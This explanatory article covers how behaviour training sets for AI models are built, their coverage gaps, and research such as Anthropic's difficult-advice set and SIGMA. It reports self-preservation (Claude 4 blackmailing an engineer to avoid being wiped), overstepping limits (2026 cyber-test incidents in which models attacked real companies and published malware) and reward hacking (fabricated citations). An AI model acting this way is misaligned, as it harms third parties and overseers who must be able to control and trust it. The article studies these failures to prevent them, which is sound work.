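# Training sets that teach AI models good and bad behaviour: how they are built, what they miss and what follows

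## What a behaviour training set is

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Developers turn such a model into an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude in two phases. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. During *post-training*, it learns from a far smaller collection of examples and graded tasks. Some of this material teaches mathematics or programming. The part that teaches the model how it should and should not act is its *behaviour training set*. Some developers derive much of this set from a *behaviour specification*, a document that describes the conduct they want.

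Pretraining alone produces a text predictor. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the example of a base model (one that has had only pretraining) that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions about capitals, as a quiz sheet would. In another of his examples, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, had to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had learned the fact, but only Tülu had also learned to answer a question with it. A model's *pretraining prior* is the behaviour it would fall back on from having learned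 to predict general text, and post-training has to work with or against it.

OpenAI set the pattern for post-training with InstructGPT, which it built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps. Contractors first wrote good responses to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict their preferences. Finally, the first model responded to further prompts and was trained on the second model's scores. The three datasets held about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts. That was enough for the contractors to prefer the outputs of a small InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. Training sets have grown since. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, ran an open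 pipeline at what they consider realistic scale, with 2.15 million question-and-response pairs, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 prompts for the final step. The order and number of stages now vary considerably, but developers still use these three kinds of data.

### One rule as three kinds of example

The rule "do not invent a citation" applies, for example, when a user asks for two published studies on whether rooftop beehives harm wild bees and the model does not reliably remember any.

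A *demonstration* is a prompt with a good response for the model to imitate. Here the response might admit that the model cannot name a study it is sure exists, and suggest some search terms and a database. Training lowers the imitation loss. Zhang and colleagues average it over all the demonstrations in the set; for a single one it is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

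In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstrated response with tokens $y_1$ to $y_N$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The term after the logarithm, $\pi_\theta(\dots)$, is the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrated token at position $k$, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11, so training to reduce the loss raises the probability of the demonstrated tokens. As Lambert points out, this is the same loss as in pretraining, except that the sum leaves out the prompt, so the model learns to write answers and not questions.

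The model can learn from the bee example that this sort of answer follows this sort of question. The example doesn't contain the invented citation, so the loss doesn't specifically penalise that mistake. It may not include the reason for the answer either. The same text fits "admit it when you don't know", "never cite studies about bees" and "send people to a database whenever they ask for sources". Demonstrations that cite real work are also risky, because if the writer knew the study and the model does not, the loss still favours producing something that looks like a reference.

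A *preference pair* is two responses to one prompt, one of them marked as better. Keep the honest answer as the preferred response and set against it a response with two neat references to articles that do not exist. Developers often use such pairs to train a *reward model*, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The usual method assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss for one pair is then

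$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_c \mid x) - r_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, $r_\theta$ the score from a reward model with parameters $\theta$, and $\sigma$ a function that turns the score difference into a probability. Suppose the reward model first scores the honest answer 0.5 and the fake references 1.5. The difference is −1, so the probability of the right preference is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the scores to 2 and 0, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. *Direct preference optimisation* skips the reward model and applies the same kind of loss to the assistant itself. It replaces each score with $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model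 and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the assistant can move from it.

Unlike the demonstration, the pair contains the bad answer. But it holds only one comparison, and the two responses differ in several ways. The honest one is probably shorter, more hesitant and free of references. A reward model could fit the pair by favouring any of those features, and it would then penalise real citations too. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the pair also doesn't show whether either response is good in absolute terms. The label's accuracy also depends on how carefully the judge checks the responses. The contractors in the study by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a judge who doesn't look up references may well pick the response with invented ones.

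In a *training environment*, the model acts, often with tools such as a search engine, and receives a score that it learns to raise. The bee question becomes an assignment to search the literature and write a one-page briefing with sources. The score can come from a reward model or from a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a grader, usually another model, checks one by one. One rubric that Lambert reprints, for a museum-exhibit request, mixes hard rules (exactly five artifacts) with looser principles (engaging language). In tasks with many steps, the model typically receives a single score at the end.

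One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. Attempt $i$, with score $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts and std their standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Imagine four briefings: one with two real sources, one with two invented sources, one with a single real source, and one that honestly reports finding nothing usable. A grader that awards a point per reference without looking it up gives them 2, 2, 1 and 0. The advantages come to +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Invention gets exactly the same push as research, and the honest blank gets the strongest push downwards. Now let the grader look up each reference and deduct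 a point for every fake. The scores become 2, −2, 1 and 0, and the advantages +1.18, −1.52, +0.51 and −0.17. The assignment and the four briefings have not changed at all.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, ran something close to the careless version. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words. All three increased. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7%, mostly because the model stopped giving a properly formatted answer. The experiment capped response length, so the padding may have left no room for the answer. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's output on held-back questions passed a check for plausible form, but this doesn't show that the cases exist. Getting a high training score without doing the task as intended is called *reward hacking*.

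Less crude graders can also go wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, which is more than admitting uncertainty earns. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing scores better only when the chance of being right exceeds one half.

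It is harder to establish whether standard post-training makes models invent citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve open models, which were successive training stages of three base models. An answer counted as fabricated if it cited a work that does not exist or a real work that does not support the claim. On questions whose sources exist but are obscure, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 5% before post-training to 57% at the end, with the steepest rise in the first stage, imitation. Asking for citations raised the post-trained models' rate from 34% to 74%. However, the base models are a poor comparison because they rarely cite anything, and Naboulsi varied the prompts but not the reward. He concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because plain instruction-following could produce the same numbers. *How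 LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 model-written citations, also links accuracy to training choices that differ between developers, but does not isolate which choices are responsible.

The forms also differ in which situations the model gets to practise in. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates learning from supplied text, which covers demonstrations and most stored preference pairs, from learning on the model's own attempts. Supplied text can introduce behaviour that the model would hardly ever produce unaided, while its own attempts give it practice in the situations it actually gets into. For example, a good demonstration never contains a half-written false reference, so it gives no practice in backing out of one. A graded task can give that practice, provided the model sometimes starts writing a false reference and the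 grader detects whether it backs out.

### Coverage and its gaps

*Coverage* is the extent to which a behaviour training set represents the range of situations a model will meet. Situations differ in the decision the model faces and the context in which it arises. The decisions include whether to invent a citation, invent a test result, help with a dangerous request, admit a mistake, or accept being switched off. Any of these can arise in many contexts. For example, a model may have to decide whether to invent a citation in a chat about bees, in a court filing, in Portuguese, at the fortieth step of an unattended research job, or under an employer's standing instruction that every report must carry ten sources. A thousand well-written chats about bees cover only a small part of this range.

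No training set can cover every situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, say they cannot list and train on every scenario in which the model might misbehave. The kinds of situation that a set leaves out or barely touches are its *coverage gaps*. The paper's example is a gap on the context axis. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the great majority of the relevant data was ordinary chat with no tool use. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but not for models that act through tools. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that where coverage is thin, a model tends to revert to its pretraining prior.

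However, a model can behave as intended in areas that its training examples barely cover. Over 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English and very few examples involved code, but Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages.

A situation is *out of distribution* when it differs from the training examples in some way that matters to the behaviour. A question about rooftop beetles is new to a model trained on examples about bees, but the change of subject probably doesn't affect whether the model invents a source. The unattended research job might well affect it, and often the only way to find out is to test the model on it.

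Testers use two main kinds of test. A *held-out test* uses a kind of scenario that developers kept out of training. How much it reveals depends on what they held out. Ouyang and colleagues tested on prompts from customers whose data they had not trained on, which guards against memorising, but the test prompts were still much the same in kind as the training prompts. A *honeypot test* gives the model a chance to do wrong in an invented scenario, to see whether it does. Kutasov and colleagues' honeypots involve blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. In a honeypot for citations, the model might be told that its client will reject any briefing with fewer than ten sources, while the search engine returns only six. The same scenario can serve as both kinds of test, as long as nobody trains on similar ones.

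Several kinds of evidence help show what a model does in situations its examples didn't cover. Developers' own records are useful because developers know what went into a set, though they also choose what to publish. Case reports on finished models can establish that a failure happened, but seldom why. Researchers can use theory to work out how much a finite set of examples leaves open, but not how a particular model will behave. Audits and surveys count what a dataset contains, if outsiders have access to it. Controlled experiments, in which researchers change the examples and hold the rest of the training fixed, come closest to showing cause, but they usually cover only a few models and a handful of tests.

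## How developers say they assemble the examples

In 2022, people still wrote or judged most of the examples, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. The workers chose the more helpful response in conversations where they asked for help, and the more harmful one in conversations where they tried to provoke the model. The more harmful response became the rejected half of a preference pair. The first large batch held about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

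Later that year Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, gave much of this work to a model in *Constitutional AI*. The model responded to a provocative prompt, criticised its own response against a written principle and revised it, and the developers trained on the revisions. A model also made the comparisons for harmlessness, while people still made those for helpfulness. Once a model can write the examples, quantity is no longer the main difficulty, because a developer can easily ask for ten thousand dilemmas. But the model may write the same few over and over.

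The recipes developers publish today share most of their steps. Developers write a behaviour specification and divide it into sections. A model invents scenarios relevant to a section, then drafts the user's messages and the assistant's responses. The same model or another one criticises and rewrites the drafts. Developers then filter out duplicates and failures, and mix the remaining examples with far more data for mathematics, code and everyday chat.

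### Anthropic's "difficult advice" set

Kutasov and colleagues describe how they built one such set, which they call "difficult advice". In each example, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around someone's oversight, and asks Claude what to do. The dilemma belongs to the user, and Claude only gives advice. The whole set comes to about 3 million tokens. The pipeline has six steps:

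1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's behaviour specification, into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it, with some written guidance.
5. Generate a response, with extra text in the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
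6. Show Claude the whole transcript and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

According to a longer description in the appendix, the process starts with a summary of the behaviour that worried the developers, which was that the model would take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude reads this summary and the constitution, lists the principles that seem relevant, proposes several types of prompt for each principle, and writes a scenario for each combination. The developers therefore aimed the set at a failure they already knew about rather than sampling the constitution evenly, although none of the conversations need resemble that failure.

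The guidance for step 4 indicates what machine-written prompts are like before anyone corrects them. Simulated users opened with "Hi there", introduced themselves by name and wrote long, well-organised messages full of background. The system prompts often described the model as having access to information it plainly didn't have, and the model then spent its response rejecting the premise.

In a transcript that the developers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks about relaxing a rule. The rule requires a person to approve any automated defence that might affect more than 10% of network capacity, and attackers have started to exploit the delay. Claude declines to name a new threshold, saying that it doesn't know the grid and that the decision belongs to the people responsible for it. It asks what caused the 2019 blackout that led to the rule. It also suggests automating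 only the defences that are easy to reverse, and approving in advance the responses to known attacks. The situation is very different from an AI blackmailing an engineer, but in both cases somebody could get a result faster by weakening human control.

Kutasov and colleagues then tested the pipeline by ablation, leaving out one step and training Claude Sonnet 4 on the result. They measured how often the model misbehaved in their honeypot tests. This misalignment rate was 22% before this training, 2% when they skipped step 4 (rewriting prompts) and 19% when they skipped step 6 (rewriting responses). They say step 6 produced a 19-fold reduction, which implies a rate of about 1% for the full pipeline.

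The 19% is surprising because the responses in that version were probably not bad. They came from a model that had instructions to follow the constitution, and most readers would likely have accepted them as sound advice. Training on them still left the rate close to where it started. For this set, then, it was not enough that a response avoided doing anything wrong. Access to the constitution can't be the whole explanation either, since the system prompt in step 5 already contained a relevant part of it. Something about the second pass mattered. It may have added reasons, removed stock phrases or simply made the responses more thorough, and the ablation doesn't separate these. (Later experiments on reasons and principles bear on the question, as do comparisons between this set and others.)

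The evidence on rewriting prompts is weaker because the difference between 1% and 2% was within the error bars. Rewriting them had no detectable effect on these honeypots, but it might still matter for conversations with real users, which the honeypots don't measure. Both ablations used responses from Claude Sonnet 4, and the developers expect that newer models could draft and rewrite in a single step.

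To vary the examples, Anthropic uses a method it calls a fanout. Claude lists about a hundred categories, then splits each into subcategories until there are several thousand. It writes several items for each subcategory together so that it can avoid repeating itself. Anthropic describes the method for synthetic documents and says it also works for conversations. The method doesn't remove every habit, so one prompt also has to forbid the names Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily.

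### SIGMA: planning the decision before the setting

A fanout varies the kind of text but not necessarily the underlying decisions. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a method from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, addresses this by planning the decisions first. A single model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.6-27B, generates the tasks, checks them, grades the responses and learns from the grades. People supply the prompts that run the process, a short list of domains and threat models, and a specification adapted in part from Claude's constitution.

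The 12 domains are business, creative writing, education, engineering, games, medicine, AI research, national security, scientific research, the environment, history, and personal relationships. A threat model here is a source of possible misbehaviour, and there are three:

- The user may have harmful intentions, and whether the request is legitimate depends on the context.
- Material from outside, such as a web page or an email, may carry planted instructions.
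- The model itself may be tempted to serve its own interests or avoid oversight.

Together these make 36 combinations. SIGMA begins with *behavioural contrasts*, because a model that wrote scenarios directly for each combination could easily produce the same dilemma 36 times with different job titles. Each contrast sets an honest action against what someone does instead, in at most a dozen words and with no setting, role or topic. An invented example is "reports the failed test vs reruns it until it passes". The prompt calls for variety in who relies on the person, whether the pressure comes from time, loyalty or measurement, whether the wrong is an act or an omission, and whether anyone ever finds out. It also includes the contrasts planned so far and allows the model to return fewer than requested if the rest would be paraphrases.

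The contrasts for each threat model are then assigned to the 12 domains in rotation, with each contrast going to one domain. For each pairing, the model writes a situation of one or two sentences that includes some pressure against the right choice. A separate call to the same model reviews the situations and drops any that are too specific, don't belong to their domain, or have no plausible good or bad version. It keeps a situation if the quality is arguable, but drops it if it is unclear whether the situation repeats an earlier one. This left 935 seed scenarios.

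SIGMA uses each contrast only once, which limits repetition but leaves most combinations of decision and context without an example. The contrast about failed tests, for instance, may appear in medicine but never in engineering. SIGMA relies on the model to apply the lesson in contexts where it wasn't shown.

Next, the model turns each seed into a pair of tasks that differ in one fact. In the published example, an assistant manages the data of an ecological monitoring project, and it runs faster if it keeps old data around. A researcher requests an analysis that needs data from an earlier phase, and the project lead approves. In one version the lead also permits the assistant to keep the old data for future queries. In the other, the lead approves a one-time analysis only. The assistant should do the analysis both times but keep the data only in the first version. Each version has its own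 rubric of six criteria. An assistant that cautiously deletes the data in the first version fails two of them, so the pair penalises needless caution as well as overreach. (The researcher's name is Dr. Chen, the first name on Anthropic's forbidden list.)

Every pair has to pass three checks, and the model revises it until it does or runs out of attempts:

- **Consistency:** a sample good response must meet the whole rubric, and sample bad responses must fail the criteria they were written to fail.
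- **Fit with the specification:** the rubric and the good response must agree with it.
- **Difficulty:** when the model attempts the two tasks without the specification, it must fail at least one criterion.

SIGMA made eight attempts per seed, each using a randomly chosen section of the specification, and 7,137 of the 7,480 attempts (95%) produced a pair that passed the check. The same model writes and checks the pairs, so a consistent misreading of the specification would also pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method amplifies the model's own interpretation.

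They trained two versions. For the imitation version, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt with the specification in view. From the responses that fully complied with it, the researchers kept the one with the best rubric score and trained the model to produce it without seeing the specification. For the reinforcement learning version, the model practised on the tasks and received the reward

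$$R = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_j\right)\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\right).$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ of the rubric and 0 if not, and $s_k$ is 1 if it complies with section $k$ of the specification and 0 if not. $M$ is the number of criteria and $K$ is the number of sections relevant to the task. A response that meets five of six criteria and complies with four of five sections scores 0.83 × 0.8 = 0.67. One that complies with every section but meets no criterion scores 0, whereas averaging the two scores would give it 0.5. The judge looks at one section at a time because a model can't reliably judge compliance with a long specification all at once.

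| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out harmful tool requests (AgentHarm, lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Completing harmless tool requests (AgentHarm, higher is better) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Blackmail, leaking and murder scenarios (Agentic Misalignment, lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Power-seeking, deception and evading shutdown (InstrumentalEval, lower is better) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
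| Ending on the right answer after a user objects (SycophancyEval, higher is better) | 84.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| Refusing harmless requests (XSTest, lower is better) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond, higher is better) | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.2 |

All the training tasks were single questions about what the model would do, while AgentHarm and Agentic Misalignment have it act through tools over many steps. The improvement clearly carried over to this format. But the training and test themes are more alike than the formats, since one of the three threat models covers temptations to protect one's goals or avoid oversight, which is roughly what Agentic Misalignment tests.

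As a comparison, the researchers had the same model write 14,976 prompts directly from the domains and threat models, with no contrasts, rubrics or checks. They then trained it to imitate responses it had written with the specification in view, an approach known as deliberative alignment. This reduced Agentic Misalignment from 79.1 to 11.6, so the simple method achieved most of the fall to 3.8 without the elaborate planning, at least on this test. Adding more tasks from the same seeds didn't steadily improve the results. They were 9.8 with one attempt per seed, 1.1 with two, 3.3 with four and 3.8 with eight.

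The evidence for the checks comes mainly from the blackmail scenario. When the researchers used the first draft of each task instead of the checked version, the Agentic Misalignment score under reinforcement learning rose from 9.0 to 20.3. Blackmail accounted for all of that rise, going from 26.7 to 61.0, while leaking stayed at zero and murder fell from 0.3 to zero. On AgentHarm, the model carried out slightly fewer harmful requests without the checks, but it also completed fewer harmless ones.

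Rewarding only compliance with the specification made the AgentHarm harm score worse than before training (26.7), and rewarding only the rubric did little to improve the Agentic Misalignment score. Removing the chapter on helpfulness from the specification reduced misbehaviour the most, but completion of harmless tool requests fell to 66.8. Much of the gain depends on the model reasoning before it responds. With reasoning switched off, the imitation version's Agentic Misalignment score rose from 3.8 to 38.4, still well below the original model's 84.0 under the same condition.

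### How much of an open recipe teaches behaviour

Fully open projects make it possible to work out how much of a model's training a dataset makes up, which the pipeline for that dataset alone doesn't show. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of models from a Swiss project led by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. The project releases its training data, code and recipes, and a charter that serves as the behaviour specification. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents another open family, with Think models that reason at length and Instruct models that respond directly. The table gives the examples each project labels as safety data.

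| Stage | Apertus 1.5 | Olmo 3 Think 7B | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 13,765 of 3,707,851 (0.4%) | 89,642 of 2,268,468 (4.0%) | 110,295 of 2,152,112 (5.1%) |
| Preference pairs | Prompts from a filtered version of the Olmo 3 Instruct set | 11,881 of 200,000 (5.9%) | 26,671 of 259,922 (10.3%) |
| Graded tasks | No safety category among 349,300 | No safety category among 104,869 | No safety category among 171,950 |
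| Charter training | 8,354 prompts, smaller model only | None | None |

These shares understate how much of the data teaches behaviour, because ordinary chat data also teaches a model how to act, such as whether to admit ignorance or how to take criticism. They also count examples rather than tokens. Even so, safety data is a small part of both recipes, and its share of the demonstrations is more than ten times as large for Olmo as for Apertus.

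A small share can still have a large effect. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports an early study in which an AI agent designed the alignment training for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 examples, this training brought the model close to the released model's alignment scores. Safety scores can also change without any safety data. Olmo's developers extended the graded practice of their 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 steps to 2,300, and its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although none of the task categories was safety. The general chat tasks may have contributed, since a model graded those responses for overall quality.

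Both projects paired existing safety prompts with newer responses. Olmo's prompts come from three public collections published in 2024, and for the Think models the developers had another model, DeepSeek R1, write new responses. Xu and colleagues found that responses in an existing collection, Llama-Nemotron Safety, sometimes refused harmless requests and occasionally helped with dangerous ones, so they had one model rewrite the responses and another check them. This focus on responses fits Anthropic's finding that response quality matters a great deal. But better responses to old prompts don't add new situations, so a project that reuses prompts also misses the situations that the original collections left out.

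Some of the work on the Apertus data extends the range of situations the examples cover. A model that sees tools only in conversations where it should use them never learns when not to use them, so the developers added tool descriptions to 131,557 conversations that don't need a tool.

Apertus also has a training stage devoted to its charter. The model responds to a prompt, and a judge model compares the response with the charter and writes advice on how to follow it more closely. The developers then add this advice to the prompt and recalculate the probability of each token in the original response. Training moves the model towards those probabilities when it sees the prompt alone, so that it learns to behave as if it had received the advice. Only the smaller model went through this stage before release. The developers dropped the stage for the larger model because it got worse at mathematics,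 and found out after release that the cause was an inconsistent setting in the software that splits text into tokens.

How much of each kind of data goes into the final mix depends on what the developers measure. In one experiment, Olmo 3 Instruct's developers added one category of data at a time to a base mix of 100,000 examples. Adding safety data gave the lowest average benchmark score of all nine mixes, 27.0 against 29.0 for the base mix. But the eight benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, chat and instruction following, and none of them tests safety. The developers kept some safety data anyway, because their policy was to include a portion of every dataset that helped on at least one evaluation in their full suite.

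### What the records cannot show

Few developers are this open. Xu and colleagues point out that the most capable models are available only through their owners' interfaces, and that even the strongest downloadable ones typically come without their data, code or recipes. Anthropic's account of its difficult advice set includes the steps, some of the prompts and one full transcript, but not the set itself. It gives the set's size but not the share of a released Claude model's training data that the set makes up.

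Developers also publish only part of what they do. Kutasov and colleagues say that going through many variants of their datasets was one of the most important parts of the work, but they report only a handful. They attribute part of Claude's improvement to "more prosaic" changes in data, training environments and rewards, which they describe in less detail. They also warn other laboratories that undocumented details of their setup may matter. Their ablations are good evidence that rewriting responses helped in this pipeline, but much weaker evidence that the pipeline explains how the released models behave.

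Even public records of training data need checking. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), in which outsiders attacked Apertus 1.5 to find weaknesses, reports about 16,000 safety demonstrations, while the developers' own table lists 13,765. The higher figure may have been counted before filtering.

Situations the developers never thought to include are the hardest thing to find in any of these records, because a critic model can log its rejections only of scenarios that were proposed. Borrowing makes this worse, because the same omission can spread from one developer to the next. SIGMA's specification draws on Anthropic's constitution, and its list of domains comes from OpenAI researchers' work on beneficial traits. SIGMA's process is unlikely to add a kind of situation that is missing from both sources.

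When data is open, outsiders can at least look for gaps. The Apertus tables and text show that only about 30,000 of the 3.7 million demonstrations (under 1%) have three or more turns. Multilingual and regional data make up 41% of the demonstrations, but the prompts for the charter stage are all in English.

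## Case reports of gaps found in finished models

Every behaviour training set leaves out most situations, so anyone who looks for a gap after a failure is almost certain to find one. Blaming the gap requires some sign that the missing examples would have prevented the failure, and some reason to think that the rest of the training wasn't pushing the model towards it. Rewards are the main rival explanation. A model that earned high rewards by cheating or by flattering people may have learned to misbehave from the training it had, regardless of which examples were missing.

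### Claude 4 and the blackmail scenarios

In 2025, Anthropic published a study in which AI models worked as agents in fictional companies and faced ethical dilemmas. In one scenario, the model reads a company's email, learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe the model, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Models from across the industry, including Claude 4, sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues quote typical reasoning from this scenario. The model, whose goal was to serve American interests, argued that it could not do so if it was wiped. It recognised that using the affair might count as blackmail, called this an ethical grey area, and gave more weight to its goal.

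Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed while training was still under way. The assessment also found that the models had become easier to manipulate with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training) and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic didn't know at first what was behind the blackmail, and Kutasov and colleagues list three hypotheses:

1. The behaviour training was rewarding this kind of conduct by accident.
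2. The conduct was a bad generalisation from other parts of training, such as the tasks that teach capabilities.
3. The behaviour training had a gap, and the model reverted to its pretraining prior.

Anthropic's researchers now think Claude 4 misbehaved in the scenario largely because it had to act through tools, which its chat-based behaviour data barely covered. They think the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as the AI in such a story would. It had probably learned how fictional AIs behave from science fiction, where many of them behave badly.

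Kutasov and colleagues tested this idea by changing the AI's name. They put Claude Sonnet 4 through a scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research, calling it Claude in some versions and a randomly chosen name in others. The model misbehaved significantly more often under the other names, although the rate was still quite high for Claude. So some of the chat training did carry over to a situation with tools, and it seems to have been attached to the character called Claude. In a similar later finding, models that Anthropic had trained on documents about Claude's constitution still gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", as did Claude Opus 4.5.

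The name test is good evidence that the Claude character restrains the model, but much weaker evidence about where the restrained tendency came from. A tendency to sabotage would show more clearly under another name whether it came from science fiction or from rewards for reaching a goal at any cost. A better test is to change the prior itself. Kutasov and colleagues did this by training a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs, none written with blackmail or the other honeypots in mind, and the model then misbehaved less in the honeypot tests.

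To rule out the first two hypotheses, the researchers trained several versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning and tested them along the way. Even the version without any special alignment training improved. This counts against the first hypothesis, because accidental rewards for bad conduct should have made the model worse. It is only weak evidence about the second, because the researchers used only environments that target harmlessness, while the second hypothesis concerns the rest of the training, including coding, mathematics and long tasks with tools. If those had taught Claude 4 to put its goal first, this experiment would not have detected it.

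The experiment that most directly tested the suspected gap added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat-style training environments. The model then improved on the honeypots slightly faster. This is a small effect for the supposed main cause, but the tools were never useful for the tasks, so the experiment only partly filled the gap. Models from other companies failed in the same way. This could support the pretraining explanation, since they had all learned from much the same internet text, but other developers may well have shared Anthropic's reliance on chat data or its way of rewarding results.

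Anthropic then broadened its training environments and added the advice conversations, documents and stories discussed in later sections. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same tests. The score doesn't show which change was responsible, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that it covers only the scenarios they tested. Their diagnosis is plausible and has some experimental support, but they have not ruled out that capabilities training contributed.

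### Claude models on real systems in 2026

In 2026, Claude models harmed real organisations during tests that were supposed to be sealed off. Anthropic analysed four such incidents in an assessment published that September. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, and each run included roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In every run, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. No prompt specified which systems were off limits. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released products.

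- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It decided that the internet it could reach was a replica, broke into an unrelated system, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
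- **Claude Opus 4.7** came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It noted that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, and attacked it.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it eventually broke into a third party's system.

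In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think their targets were simulated. It later withdrew that judgement because it had relied too much on what the models said about their own beliefs. The September assessment identifies two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness.

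The evidence for biased reasoning in Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the task. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also edited the transcripts and had the models continue from the edited point. When it added hints that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that it was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A flat statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped the model from continuing by the same route, although in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to touch only the systems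 named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when placed three turns earlier.

The other models responded to different cues. More evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, but a notice forbidding access cut its rate of further contact with the company's system from 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. When Anthropic gave the internal model a penalty-free way to end a broken task, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target. These models therefore seem to have learned that they should respect boundaries and could do so when the situation was clear, but they failed to when the evidence was mixed and they had no permitted way to finish.

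Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within bounds. This gap in testing explains why nobody saw the problem before release, but it doesn't explain why the models behaved that way.

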